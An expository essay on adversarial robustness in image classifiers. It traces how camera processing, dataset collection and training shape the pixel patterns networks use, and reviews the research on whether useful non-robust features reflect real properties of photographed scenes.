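# Whether predictive non-robust image features pick out real properties of scenes

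## How a scene becomes an image that a network can classify

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label for it, such as "whippet" or "container ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long chain of simple arithmetic operations to the image. These operations use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples. Part of the networks' accuracy appears to come from patterns in the pixels that people cannot see. A change to the image too small for a person to notice can remove or reverse such a pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave evidence that these patterns predict the correct label on new photographs, which noise would not do.

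Researchers disagree about what the patterns are. The patterns might be properties of the photographed objects that people miss, but they might also come from the camera, the way people assembled the dataset, or the network itself. All of these affect the same pixels, so it helps to follow one photograph from the scene to the classifier.

### From the dog to the file

Suppose someone photographs a whippet on a lawn with a phone. The dog's coat absorbs some wavelengths of sunlight and reflects others, and a little of the reflected light passes through the lens. That light already depends on both the coat and the sun. Because of the lens, less light reaches the edges of the sensor than its centre, and the camera later corrects for this with a mask that the manufacturer measured in the factory.

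The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements, usually one per pixel, that turn light into electrical charge. Each element sits under a red, green or blue filter, so it records only one of the three colour values that the finished image needs at every pixel. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore interpolated (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, *Mobile Computational Photography*, 2021).

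Demosaicing also changes the noise. The charge in each element fluctuates at random, partly from heat in the electronics and partly because light arrives in discrete photons. In the raw recording, the fluctuation at one pixel is unrelated to the fluctuation at the next. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) reports that demosaicing correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels, because it computes missing values from the pixels nearby. This leaves a regular pattern across the whole picture that does not come from the dog and that a person would probably not notice.

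The camera then processes the image in several more steps, whose order varies by manufacturer. It estimates the colour of the illumination and divides it out, so that a white coat looks white in both shade and sun (white balance). It also adjusts the colours to suit the manufacturer's preferences. According to Delbracio and colleagues, manufacturers may tune the same camera differently for different markets, with slightly more vivid colours in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. The camera compresses the sensor's 1,024 or more brightness levels into a smaller range, often 256, and smooths away noise. Many phones also merge several exposures into one picture. The HDR+ method on Google's phones combines between two and eight. Finally, the software may resize the image, and it usually saves the result as a JPEG, which shrinks the file by discarding fine detail.

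These steps from scene to stored file make up the imaging chain. An imaging trace is a pattern that comes from one of these steps rather than from the scene. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) separates properties fixed at capture (camera model, exposure, aperture, focal length) from those anyone can change afterwards (JPEG quality, sharpening, resizing). The distinction matters because changes of the second kind accumulate after the photograph leaves the phone. A website may shrink and recompress it, and whoever trains a network on it will probably resize it again.

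### From the file to the dataset

The owner posts the picture online, and a search engine indexes it. Most of the photographs in ImageNet, a collection used in much of the research on image classifiers, got there this way. "ImageNet" usually means the part that researchers used for an annual competition, which has 1,000 categories, including 120 dog breeds.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the images were collected. For each category, the organisers sent several search engines the category's name, longer versions of it, and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. For "whippet", the longer versions included "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". Paid online workers then compared the candidate images with a definition of the category and marked those that contained the object. An image entered the dataset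 only if a convincing majority of the workers who judged it agreed that it contained the object.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) stresses that a picture's label is the category whose search query retrieved it. Workers only confirmed that label and did not write down what they saw in the picture. A picture of a whippet, its owner and a bicycle is labelled "whippet" if that was the search term. The labels are still mostly correct. Russakovsky's team found five errors when they checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand.

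Correct labels do not guarantee a representative sample, however. The whippet photographs in a dataset depend on what people post and what search engines return. Suppose many of them were taken at race meetings, where photographers use long lenses and fast shutter speeds. A blurred background and a certain grain would then correlate with the label "whippet", though neither is a property of whippets. This would be a dataset regularity, which is a correlation between a pattern and a label that holds because of how people chose, collected or labelled the images.

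### Training on some images, testing on others

Before a photograph enters a typical ImageNet network, software scales and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. The classifier maps those numbers to 1,000 scores, one for each category, and the category with the highest score is its prediction.

Training starts from random weights. The software runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the correct categories get low scores. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. It repeats this many times over the 1,281,167 images in ImageNet's training set.

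A network with enough weights could memorise its training images, so researchers measure its accuracy on a held-out set of images that they did not use for training. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The competition held out 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for the final test.

The loss falls whenever the scores fit the labels better, whatever pattern in the pixels caused the improvement. A feature here is any function that takes an image and returns a number. One feature might measure how furry the image looks, and another might measure a faint relation between neighbouring pixels that no person would think to compute. If both predict the label equally well, the loss is no lower for using the first. Ilyas and colleagues write that, to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears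 is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. Strictly, this holds only for the loss, because the network's design and training procedure can still make some patterns easier to learn than others.

Testing on held-out images does not remove the problem, because ImageNet's organisers gathered the validation and test images by the same strategy as the training images. Any pattern introduced by the search engines, photographers or cameras is therefore likely to appear in all three sets. A network with high accuracy on held-out images has done more than memorise, but it may be relying on those patterns rather than on anything about dogs.

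The difference shows under distribution shift, when the images a network is later given differ systematically from those it learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Robustness quantification* (2025) mentions medical data from one hospital and patients in another. A pattern that depended on the first hospital's equipment may predict nothing in the second. It is less safe to infer from such a failure that the pattern was not a real property of the scene, because real properties can also become useless under a shift, as a whippet's coat colour does in a black-and-white photograph.

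### The panda and the gibbon

Accuracy on ordinary photographs, held-out or not, also doesn't show how small a change can alter a network's answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a 2014 Google network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint pattern, the network labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. The pattern alone looks like coloured static, and the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

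An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a network mislabel it. The method behind the panda picture adapts the calculation used in training, which finds how to change each weight to lower the loss. Here the weights stay fixed, and the software calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It then changes every value accordingly, by the same tiny amount.

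Such tiny shifts can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If every value moves by ε in the worst direction, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. For an image of 150,528 values, each shifted by 4/255 of its full range, the sum moves by about 2,360m. Random noise of the same strength has no effect on average, because its upward and downward shifts cancel. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like linear sums for the same reasoning to apply. This argument does not explain what in the photographs gave the weights their values.

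An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The panda needed a shift of about one step on that scale. Researchers usually limit the change to 4/255 for ImageNet, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124. For CIFAR-10, a popular set of very small images in ten categories, the usual limit is 8/255. Whether a feature counts as non-robust (roughly, predictive until an adversary makes a permitted change) depends on the limit researchers choose.

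The main defence is adversarial training. For each training image, the software searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed image correctly. The resulting network, called a robust network, relies less than a standard network on patterns that a small change can reverse.

Robust networks are only partly protected against attack. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong robust networks that correctly label between 71.0% and 79.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, but only between 42.2% and 62.3% under attack with changes of up to 4/255. Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with standard networks of the same design and found that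 the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

A natural explanation for that gap is that robust networks don't use some patterns that help. The gap is only suggestive evidence for this, because labelling worst-case images is a harder task and may take up capacity that a network would otherwise use for ordinary images. Adversarial training also doesn't always reduce accuracy. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow's team found that it lowered the error rate slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

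### Properties of the dog and properties of the pixels

Research on perception distinguishes distal properties from proximal ones. Distal properties, such as the dog's breed, the length of its legs and the way its coat reflects light, belong to things in the scene. Proximal properties belong to the input, which for a classifier is the array of pixel values. They include the value of each pixel and any statistic computed from the array.

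If the sun goes behind a cloud, the raw pixel values for the whippet's coat change although the coat does not. The camera's white balance is meant to correct for this, but the stored values will be off if the camera's estimate of the illumination is wrong. Different scenes can also produce nearly the same array. For example, a sharp photograph of a printed photograph of a whippet can nearly match the original, even with no dog in front of the lens.

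A network receives only the proximal array, so every feature is a function of that array. A feature may also track something distal, but the array alone may not show whether it does. For example, a faint alternation of light and dark between neighbouring pixels could come from the short hairs of a dog's coat, from the camera's demosaicing, or from a website that sharpened the picture. The camera and the website are real causes of the pattern, but they are not part of the scene.

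For the patterns that people cannot see, that a tiny change can reverse and that still predict the label, there are five candidate answers:

- The pattern reflects a property of the scene, such as a fine regularity in the coat that human vision does not pick up.
- It is an imaging trace, left by a step such as demosaicing or compression.
- It is a dataset regularity, and predicts the label only because of how people gathered and labelled the pictures.
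- It is a quirk of the network, which a network of another design, or with another training history, would not share.
- It is an artefact, a systematic product of the way a processing method interacts with the world. Lens flare is a familiar case: it is no object in the scene, yet it carries information about where the light was.

The candidates overlap. For example, an imaging trace can help predict "whippet" only if people took or processed whippet pictures differently from the others, and that difference is itself a dataset regularity. The right candidate may also vary from feature to feature, even within one network, which could rely on coat texture for whippets and on compression for container ships.

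## What makes a feature predictive and non-robust

Testing those candidates requires first specifying which features they are meant to explain. Ilyas and colleagues supplied the definitions that much of the later research has adopted. These definitions refer to images, labels and the changes an adversary may make to an image, but not to the photographed scene or to what a person can see.

### The definitions

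Suppose there are only two categories. Each image x has a label y, which is +1 for "whippet" and −1 for "greyhound". The training and test sets are samples from a distribution D of image-label pairs, which one can picture as an endless supply of labelled photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature f (a function from images to numbers) so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over D, which makes features in different units comparable. A feature is ρ-useful (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if

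E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0.

E is the average over pairs from D. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature's sign matches the label's and negative when it doesn't. If the two labels are equally common, this average is the correlation between the feature and the label, and cannot exceed 1. If a feature's sign is reliably the opposite of the label's, its negative, −f, is useful.

A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful (γ is gamma) if

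E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where γ > 0 and the minimum is over all δ in Δ(x).

Here δ is a change to the pixel values, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the adversary may make to image x, for instance all those that shift each colour value by at most 4/255. The adversary knows the label and picks the worst permitted change for each image separately, before the average is taken.

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Under this strict definition, its worst-case average is negative, so the adversary can reverse the correlation, not just remove it. Looser usage also includes features whose correlation drops to zero, but the difference matters little.

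A feature's usefulness is an average over images, so a useful feature can mislead on many individual ones. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and a robust network of the same design on ImageNet's validation images. On 10% of the images, only the standard network was right, and on 4.3%, only the robust one was. They attribute the 4.3% to non-robust features that contradict the label. Some of that 4.3% is probably ordinary disagreement, which any two separately trained networks would show.

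Some researchers use slightly different definitions. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, reserve "feature" for a unit in the last layer before a network's output, and call what it responds to a "pattern", which they define as a set of images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, call a feature non-robust if it correlates with a wrong label after an adversary makes the change that most raises the whole network's loss. A fragile feature that the network hardly uses might still correlate with the correct label after that change, though it would count as non-robust under the 2019 definition.

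A network can also be vulnerable because of features that predict nothing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, describe a classifier that gives a large weight to a feature that doesn't help it classify new images. An adversary can exploit that weight as easily as the weight on a predictive feature. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, argue that the 2019 theory overlooks adversarial examples that do not directly use predictive features. So a successful attack does not by itself show that a predictive non-robust feature exists.

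### Four hundred weak features

The definitions grew out of a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In a version with round numbers, one strong feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 400 weak features follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, and their fluctuations are independent.

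A single weak feature has the right sign about 54% of the time. The sum of all 400 has a mean of 40 times the label. Its standard deviation is only 20, because it grows with the square root of the number of features as independent fluctuations partly cancel. The mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, so the sum has the right sign about 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature.

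Now let an adversary shift every feature by up to 0.2. Each weak feature's mean moves from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label, and the sum's mean moves from 40 to −40 times the label. The sum is then right about 2.3% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.8 and keeps its sign. After the rescaling that the definitions require, the figures are:

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
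|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 0.80 | 0.60 | 90% | 90% |
| One weak feature | 0.10 | −0.10 | 54% | 46% |
| Sum of the 400 weak features | 0.89 | −0.89 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

As with the panda, the shifts cause errors because they are coordinated. Random shifts of 0.2 would leave the sum right about 97.5% of the time.

A classifier has to use the weak features to reach the highest accuracy on unaltered images. The best combination of all 401 features is right about 98.8% of the time on unaltered images and about 6.7% of the time under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove a general limit for this kind of data that holds regardless of the amount of training data. When the strong feature is right 90% of the time, a classifier's accuracy under attack is at most nine times its error rate on unaltered images, so a classifier that is 98% accurate on unaltered images is at most 18% accurate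 under attack.

This limit depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, though standard training still finds a fragile one. The limit also depends heavily on the weak features being independent. If their fluctuations had a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, their sum would give the right label only about 81% of the time. Four hundred patterns with a common cause, such as one sharpening filter, might well fluctuate together.

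There is some evidence that real classifiers behave like the model. Tsipras's team trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlated only weakly with the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Standard training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier.

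With the same means and spreads, the 400 features would give the same figures in the table whether they came from a whippet's short hairs or from JPEG compression. So we can't tell whether a feature comes from the dog just by knowing that it meets the definition of useful and non-robust.

### Two ways of measuring a change

In a second model, Ilyas and colleagues worked out exactly where the fragility comes from. The model has two categories, each a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread. The clouds have the same shape and are centred at μ and −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The classifier estimates μ and Σ from examples, then assigns each new point to the cloud more likely to have produced it.

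For this classifier, the size that matters for a change δ is not its length in pixel values but

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ),

which is called the Mahalanobis length. Roughly, it measures the change in standard deviations of the data. A step in a direction where the data barely vary counts for a lot, and an equally long step where they vary widely counts for little. The adversary's limit uses ordinary length, in which all directions count alike.

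For example, suppose the horizontal centres of the clouds are at 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Horizontal position alone identifies the category 84% of the time. The vertical centres are at 0.1 and −0.1, but the standard deviation is only 0.05, so vertical position alone identifies it 97.7% of the time. A horizontal push of 0.2 toward the other cloud is a fifth of a standard deviation and lowers accuracy to 79%. A vertical push of the same size is four standard deviations and lowers it to 2.3%.

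Non-robustness in this model is a mismatch between the geometry of the data and the distance measure chosen for the adversary. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total spread, the adversary does the least harm when the data spread equally in all directions. They also show that a classifier trained adversarially still learns the correct centres but treats the clouds as rounder than they are. It therefore gives less weight to the narrow directions, even though these are informative.

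The same feature, on the same data, can be non-robust under one measure of the adversary's change and robust under another. The average of the 400 weak features also has a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the limit of 0.2 applies to each feature separately, the adversary can reverse that average. If 0.2 instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, spreading the change evenly over 400 features moves each by only 0.01, and the average is still right 96.4% of the time.

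Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people choose the measure of similarity. I think that is right as far as the model goes, though the choice is hardly arbitrary, since people pick limits that roughly match what looks unchanged to them. But what looks unchanged depends on the viewer, and a whippet's coat would be the same if researchers had chosen a different limit.

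### Ensembles and containments

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what such features look like in the simplest case, a weighted sum of pixel values. If a is the list of weights, then

usefulness under attack = E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖Σ.

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. In the second, ε is the size of the largest change the adversary can make, ‖a‖\* is the most a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and ‖a‖Σ is how much the sum varies across the dataset. A feature is fragile if an adversary can move it far compared with its natural variation.

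Goh split the CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs into a standard set of components (their singular vectors), then applied the formula. The finer-grained components were less robust but also less useful. None stood out as both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined components in two ways to build features that were both.

An ensemble, such as the sum of the 400 weak features, adds up many fragile components that are each nearly useless alone, with signs chosen to match their correlations with the label. A containment mixes one robust, useful feature with one fragile, useless feature. For example, one containment adds the strong feature from the table to the sum of 225 pure-noise values divided by 15, which has a variance of 1 and no relation to the label. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of about 0.57. An adversary who can shift every value by 0.2 can move the noise part by 3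 and lower the mixture's usefulness to about −1.7.

Both constructions are useful non-robust features under the 2019 definition. In the ensemble, the fragile part predicts the label, whereas in the containment it is only noise added to a robust signal. If all such features were containments, the fragile patterns would carry no information about the label, so there would be no mystery about what they are.

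Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiments rule this out. In the relevant experiment, they altered each training image slightly until a network gave it a particular wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. If the feature were a containment, the alteration would flip only its useless part. Its predictive part would stay the same and be paired with the wrong label, so the new network would learn the wrong association and fail on ordinary test images, but it did not fail. Goh had already noted that the experiment distinguishes the two constructions.

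I find the reply convincing against the claim that all predictive non-robust features are containments. But a network could still use containments alongside ensembles, and the definition doesn't distinguish the two. Ilyas and colleagues concede this, and Goh called finding a definition that does so an open problem.

### Non-robust, imperceptible, high-frequency, unintelligible

Researchers often conflate these four notions. For example, Zhang and colleagues introduce non-robust features as subtle, high-frequency patterns that humans cannot perceive. Ilyas and colleagues call them "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and Mouton and colleagues describe the features' unintelligibility as a side-effect of their brittleness.

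"Non-robust" describes how a feature responds to permitted changes. A pattern or a change is imperceptible if a person cannot see it in the picture. It is high-frequency if brightness rises and falls over a few pixels rather than across the whole picture. It is unintelligible if a person cannot connect it with the label, whether or not they can see it.

A predictive feature can be non-robust without being high-frequency or hard to understand. Suppose that whippet pictures in some dataset have an average brightness of 122 on the scale from 0 to 255, greyhound pictures have 118, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Average brightness then identifies the breed 97.7% of the time, but darkening a whippet picture by 4 steps, which is hard to see, usually reverses the answer. The feature is still easy to understand, and it has the lowest possible frequency because it is an average over the whole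 picture.

When a distant zebra's stripes are two pixels wide, they are high-frequency, but people can still see them and know what they mean. Changing each pixel's brightness by up to 4 steps cannot hide a contrast of 150 steps between dark and light stripes, so a feature that responds to the stripes can be robust.

Experiments on real networks also show that non-robust features need not be high-frequency. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) attribute the confusion between the two partly to early defences such as blurring and JPEG compression, which seemed to work on CIFAR-10. They measured which frequencies in an attack most affected a network's output. For standard networks, these were high on CIFAR-10 but low to middle on ImageNet. On the larger datasets, people could not see low-frequency attacks either, so an imperceptible change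 need not be fine-grained.

Maiya and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset alone, which seems too strong because Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found differences between kinds of network on the same dataset. Attacks worked mainly through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and through low and middle frequencies in vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that attacks confined to either low or high frequencies succeed against models that handle both images and text. All these experiments show which frequencies a network is sensitive to, but not whether those frequencies also predict the label.

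High-frequency content may also have little effect outside its original image. Zhang's team took the images that only their robust network labelled correctly and removed the high frequencies. The standard network then labelled 31.8% of them correctly. But when the team transplanted those high frequencies onto other images, the standard network gave the new image the original's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, barely more than the 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 labels at random. The combination of fine detail with a particular coarse layout apparently misled the network.

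If the adversary is allowed large changes, a feature can be non-robust even though people can see it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also altered images by hand without moving any pixel by more than 40% of its range, a limit researchers had used for MNIST, and people read a different digit in 88% of cases. Under that limit, a feature that responds to the strokes people read can count as non-robust. One network was mathematically guaranteed 87% accuracy under such changes, measured against the original labels. It agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered images, because it kept giving the original answer after the digit had changed.

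A stricter limit avoids the worst cases of this, but no simple limit will make the two notions match. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always places images from the same category closer together than images from different categories is as hard as solving the classification task.

A pattern can also be visible to people but meaningless to them. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, blanked out 95% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images and left the rest unaltered. Standard networks classified these images as accurately as the full ones, although people could find nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. An adversarially trained network also made confident predictions from such images. This suggests that patterns people can't interpret need not be non-robust, though the network's training did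 not protect it against changes nearly as large as blanking out most of an image.

Researchers disagree about how meaningless such images are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which labels networks had given to strange synthetic pictures, and reported that people could do it reliably. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people choosing from 48 labels matched the network about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. They then ran a test with four labels that all suited the picture's obvious features. For an orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People matched the network 28.5% of the time in this test, compared with 25% by chance. They seem to have been guessing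 from colour and shape, which shows some understanding, but much less than the network's confidence of over 99% would suggest.

Subtle alterations can also affect people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example. The alterations were between 2 and 16 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. People chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like slightly but reliably more often than chance, even when neither picture showed a cat. If asked, they would probably have dismissed the alterations as noise.

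These findings weaken the inference, in "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible", that people can't understand a feature because it is brittle. If people still see a whippet after an adversary has reversed a feature, their judgement does not depend mainly on that feature, but they may still be able to recognise what it responds to. Springer and colleagues suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people know well, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

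To test whether robust and non-robust features respond to related patterns, researchers trained networks on images in which only non-robust features predicted the label, then tested them on images rebuilt so that only robust features did. If the patterns were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. On a nine-category version of ImageNet, the networks scored between 22% and 24%, compared with 11% for guessing, even though the researchers had assigned the training labels so that relying on robust features would lower the score.

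## Training networks on these features alone

To find out whether ordinary photographs contain predictive non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as possible, only one kind of feature predicted the label. They trained new networks on these sets and tested the networks on ordinary photographs. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's categories into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

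### Relabelling slightly altered photographs

The main experiment starts with a standard network trained on correctly labelled images. The researchers then build a new training set from the old one:

1. For each training image, they choose a target category. In one version they draw it at random. In the other they follow a fixed rule, under which every image from the first category gets the second as its target, every image from the second gets the third, and so on, with the last category wrapping round to the first.
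2. They alter the image in 100 small steps that lower the network's loss for the target category, so that the network assigns the altered image to that category.
3. They store the altered image with the target as its label and throw the original label away.

A second network, starting from random weights, trains only on the altered images and their new labels. The test uses unaltered images that neither network has trained on, with their correct labels.

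The alterations are small. The Euclidean length of the whole change is limited to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture, a change at either limit would move each colour value by about two steps on the 0–255 scale. A dog relabelled "cat" still looks like a dog, so to a person the whole training set seems mislabelled.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
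|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Picking a category at random would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The 11% baseline is a little generous to the network, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes grouped into those categories are dog breeds. If each class contributes equally many test images, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. However, a network could not have learned to do this from the fixed-target set, because the dog pictures there all had some other label.

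The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples only exploit accidents of the training sample. Suppose a faint speckle happened to be more common in the training images of frogs than in the other training images, and the first network came to rely on it. The alterations would add that speckle to images relabeled "frog", and the second network would learn to rely on it too. The second network would then do badly on the test images, as Engstrom and colleagues argue in their reply to critics, because the speckle has nothing to do with frogs there. Since the second network did well, at least some of what the alterations added must also occur in new photographs and correlate with the right categories there.

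Researchers have tuned their methods on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years, which could inflate scores. To check that this had not happened, Ilyas's team also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose images differ somewhat from the originals. The networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones.

Other researchers have reproduced the experiment. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-target version in 2026 on five collections of medical images and found accuracy well above chance on all of them.

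### Why fixed targets give stronger evidence

The random-target scores are higher but harder to interpret, because a small alteration can shift a robust feature slightly, though not reverse it, and a network may learn from that shift.

Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a clearly robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with an adversary who can shift it by only 0.1. With random targets, half the cats and half the dogs are labelled "cat" and the rest "dog", so at first the feature has no correlation with the new labels. The alterations then move it to 1.1 for cats labelled "cat", 0.9 for cats labelled "dog", −0.9 for dogs labelled "cat" and −1.1 for dogs labelled "dog", which creates a slight positive correlation. If the second network were a linear classifier, it would learn from this robust feature by giving it a small positive weight, which is enough to classify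 every ordinary cat and dog correctly.

With fixed targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat". The robust feature is 0.9 for images labelled "dog" and −0.9 for images labelled "cat", so a classifier that relies on it gets every ordinary image wrong. Robust features lower the second network's accuracy on ordinary images, and it can beat chance only if non-robust features outweigh them.

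The earlier model, with one strong feature and 400 weak ones, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an adversary shifts every feature by 0.2 toward the opposite label, and that label replaces the original. Each weak feature then has a mean of 0.1 times the new label, as it had with the old one. The strong feature's sign disagrees with the new label 90% of the time. The best classifier for these data that uses the weak features and the strong feature's sign would still be right on about 93% of unaltered examples. If the 400 features had been pure noise and the adversary had shifted them in the same way, the figure would be about 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

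Real networks scored well below 93%, and Ilyas's team could identify some of the errors. They scored the CIFAR-10 network trained on the fixed-target set a second time, counting an answer as correct if it was the category that the fixed rule assigned to the image. A network that had learned the rule from what people see in the pictures would do well on this test. This one scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the true labels. The network therefore followed the non-robust features more often when the two kinds of feature disagreed, though it gave neither answer for about 40% of the images.

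As a control, the team made the altered images with a robust network instead of a standard one. Small changes cannot easily make a robust network give the target answer, so the alterations should add few useful non-robust features. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. The fixed-target network gave the category required by the rule for 65.5% of test images, so it had mostly learned the mislabelling that a person would see. The 25.2% is well above chance, probably because the alterations nudged robust features.

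### A training set built from a robust network

The converse experiment is meant to keep the robust features and remove the others. If the training images contained only robust features that predict the label, standard training, with no adversary, should produce a fairly robust network.

People cannot list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They treated the numbers in its last layer before the output as the features it uses. Call this list of numbers g(x) for an image x. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels to minimise

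‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖,

where x_r is the adjusted image. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the robust network's features had nearly the same values for x_r as for x, and x_r received the label of x. The starting image was chosen without regard to that label. Any feature the robust network ignores should therefore keep its value from the starting image and have no correlation with the new label, provided the adjustment doesn't disturb it.

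For comparison, the team built a second set of images the same way, but using a standard network's features. These images mostly still looked like the random images they started from. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, with attacks limited in Euclidean length.

| Training | Ordinary images | Attacks up to 0.25 | Attacks up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
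| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, on images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the images from the robust network gave a much less fragile network than standard training on the originals. Because only the images differed, Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no single part of standard training, such as the network's design or the method of adjusting its weights, can be the sole cause of adversarial examples.

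Later work has considerably weakened this result. The 2019 team tested the network with attacks that follow its gradient, the calculated effect of each pixel on the loss. In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022), Tsilivis, Su and Kempe built a robust set of CIFAR-10 images by the same method and trained four kinds of network on it. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, a simple convolutional network classified 52.9% of images correctly under a gradient attack, but none under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, some of which do not use gradients. None of the four kinds of network exceeded 0.4% under AutoAttack. The networks had become extremely confident about almost every image, so their gradients were close to zero around the images they classified correctly. Gradient attacks therefore failed because they had no direction to follow, even though changes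 that would fool the networks existed.

That result seems to depend on the training details, though it would be fatal if it held in general. Li, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023) point out that the 2022 experiments left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly varying the training images, for instance by cropping or flipping them. When Li's team trained on rebuilt images under more usual conditions, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.9% for changes of length up to 0.5, close to the 21.9% from 2019 but far below what adversarial training achieves. They conclude that robust features extracted in this way are not enough to make a network robust.

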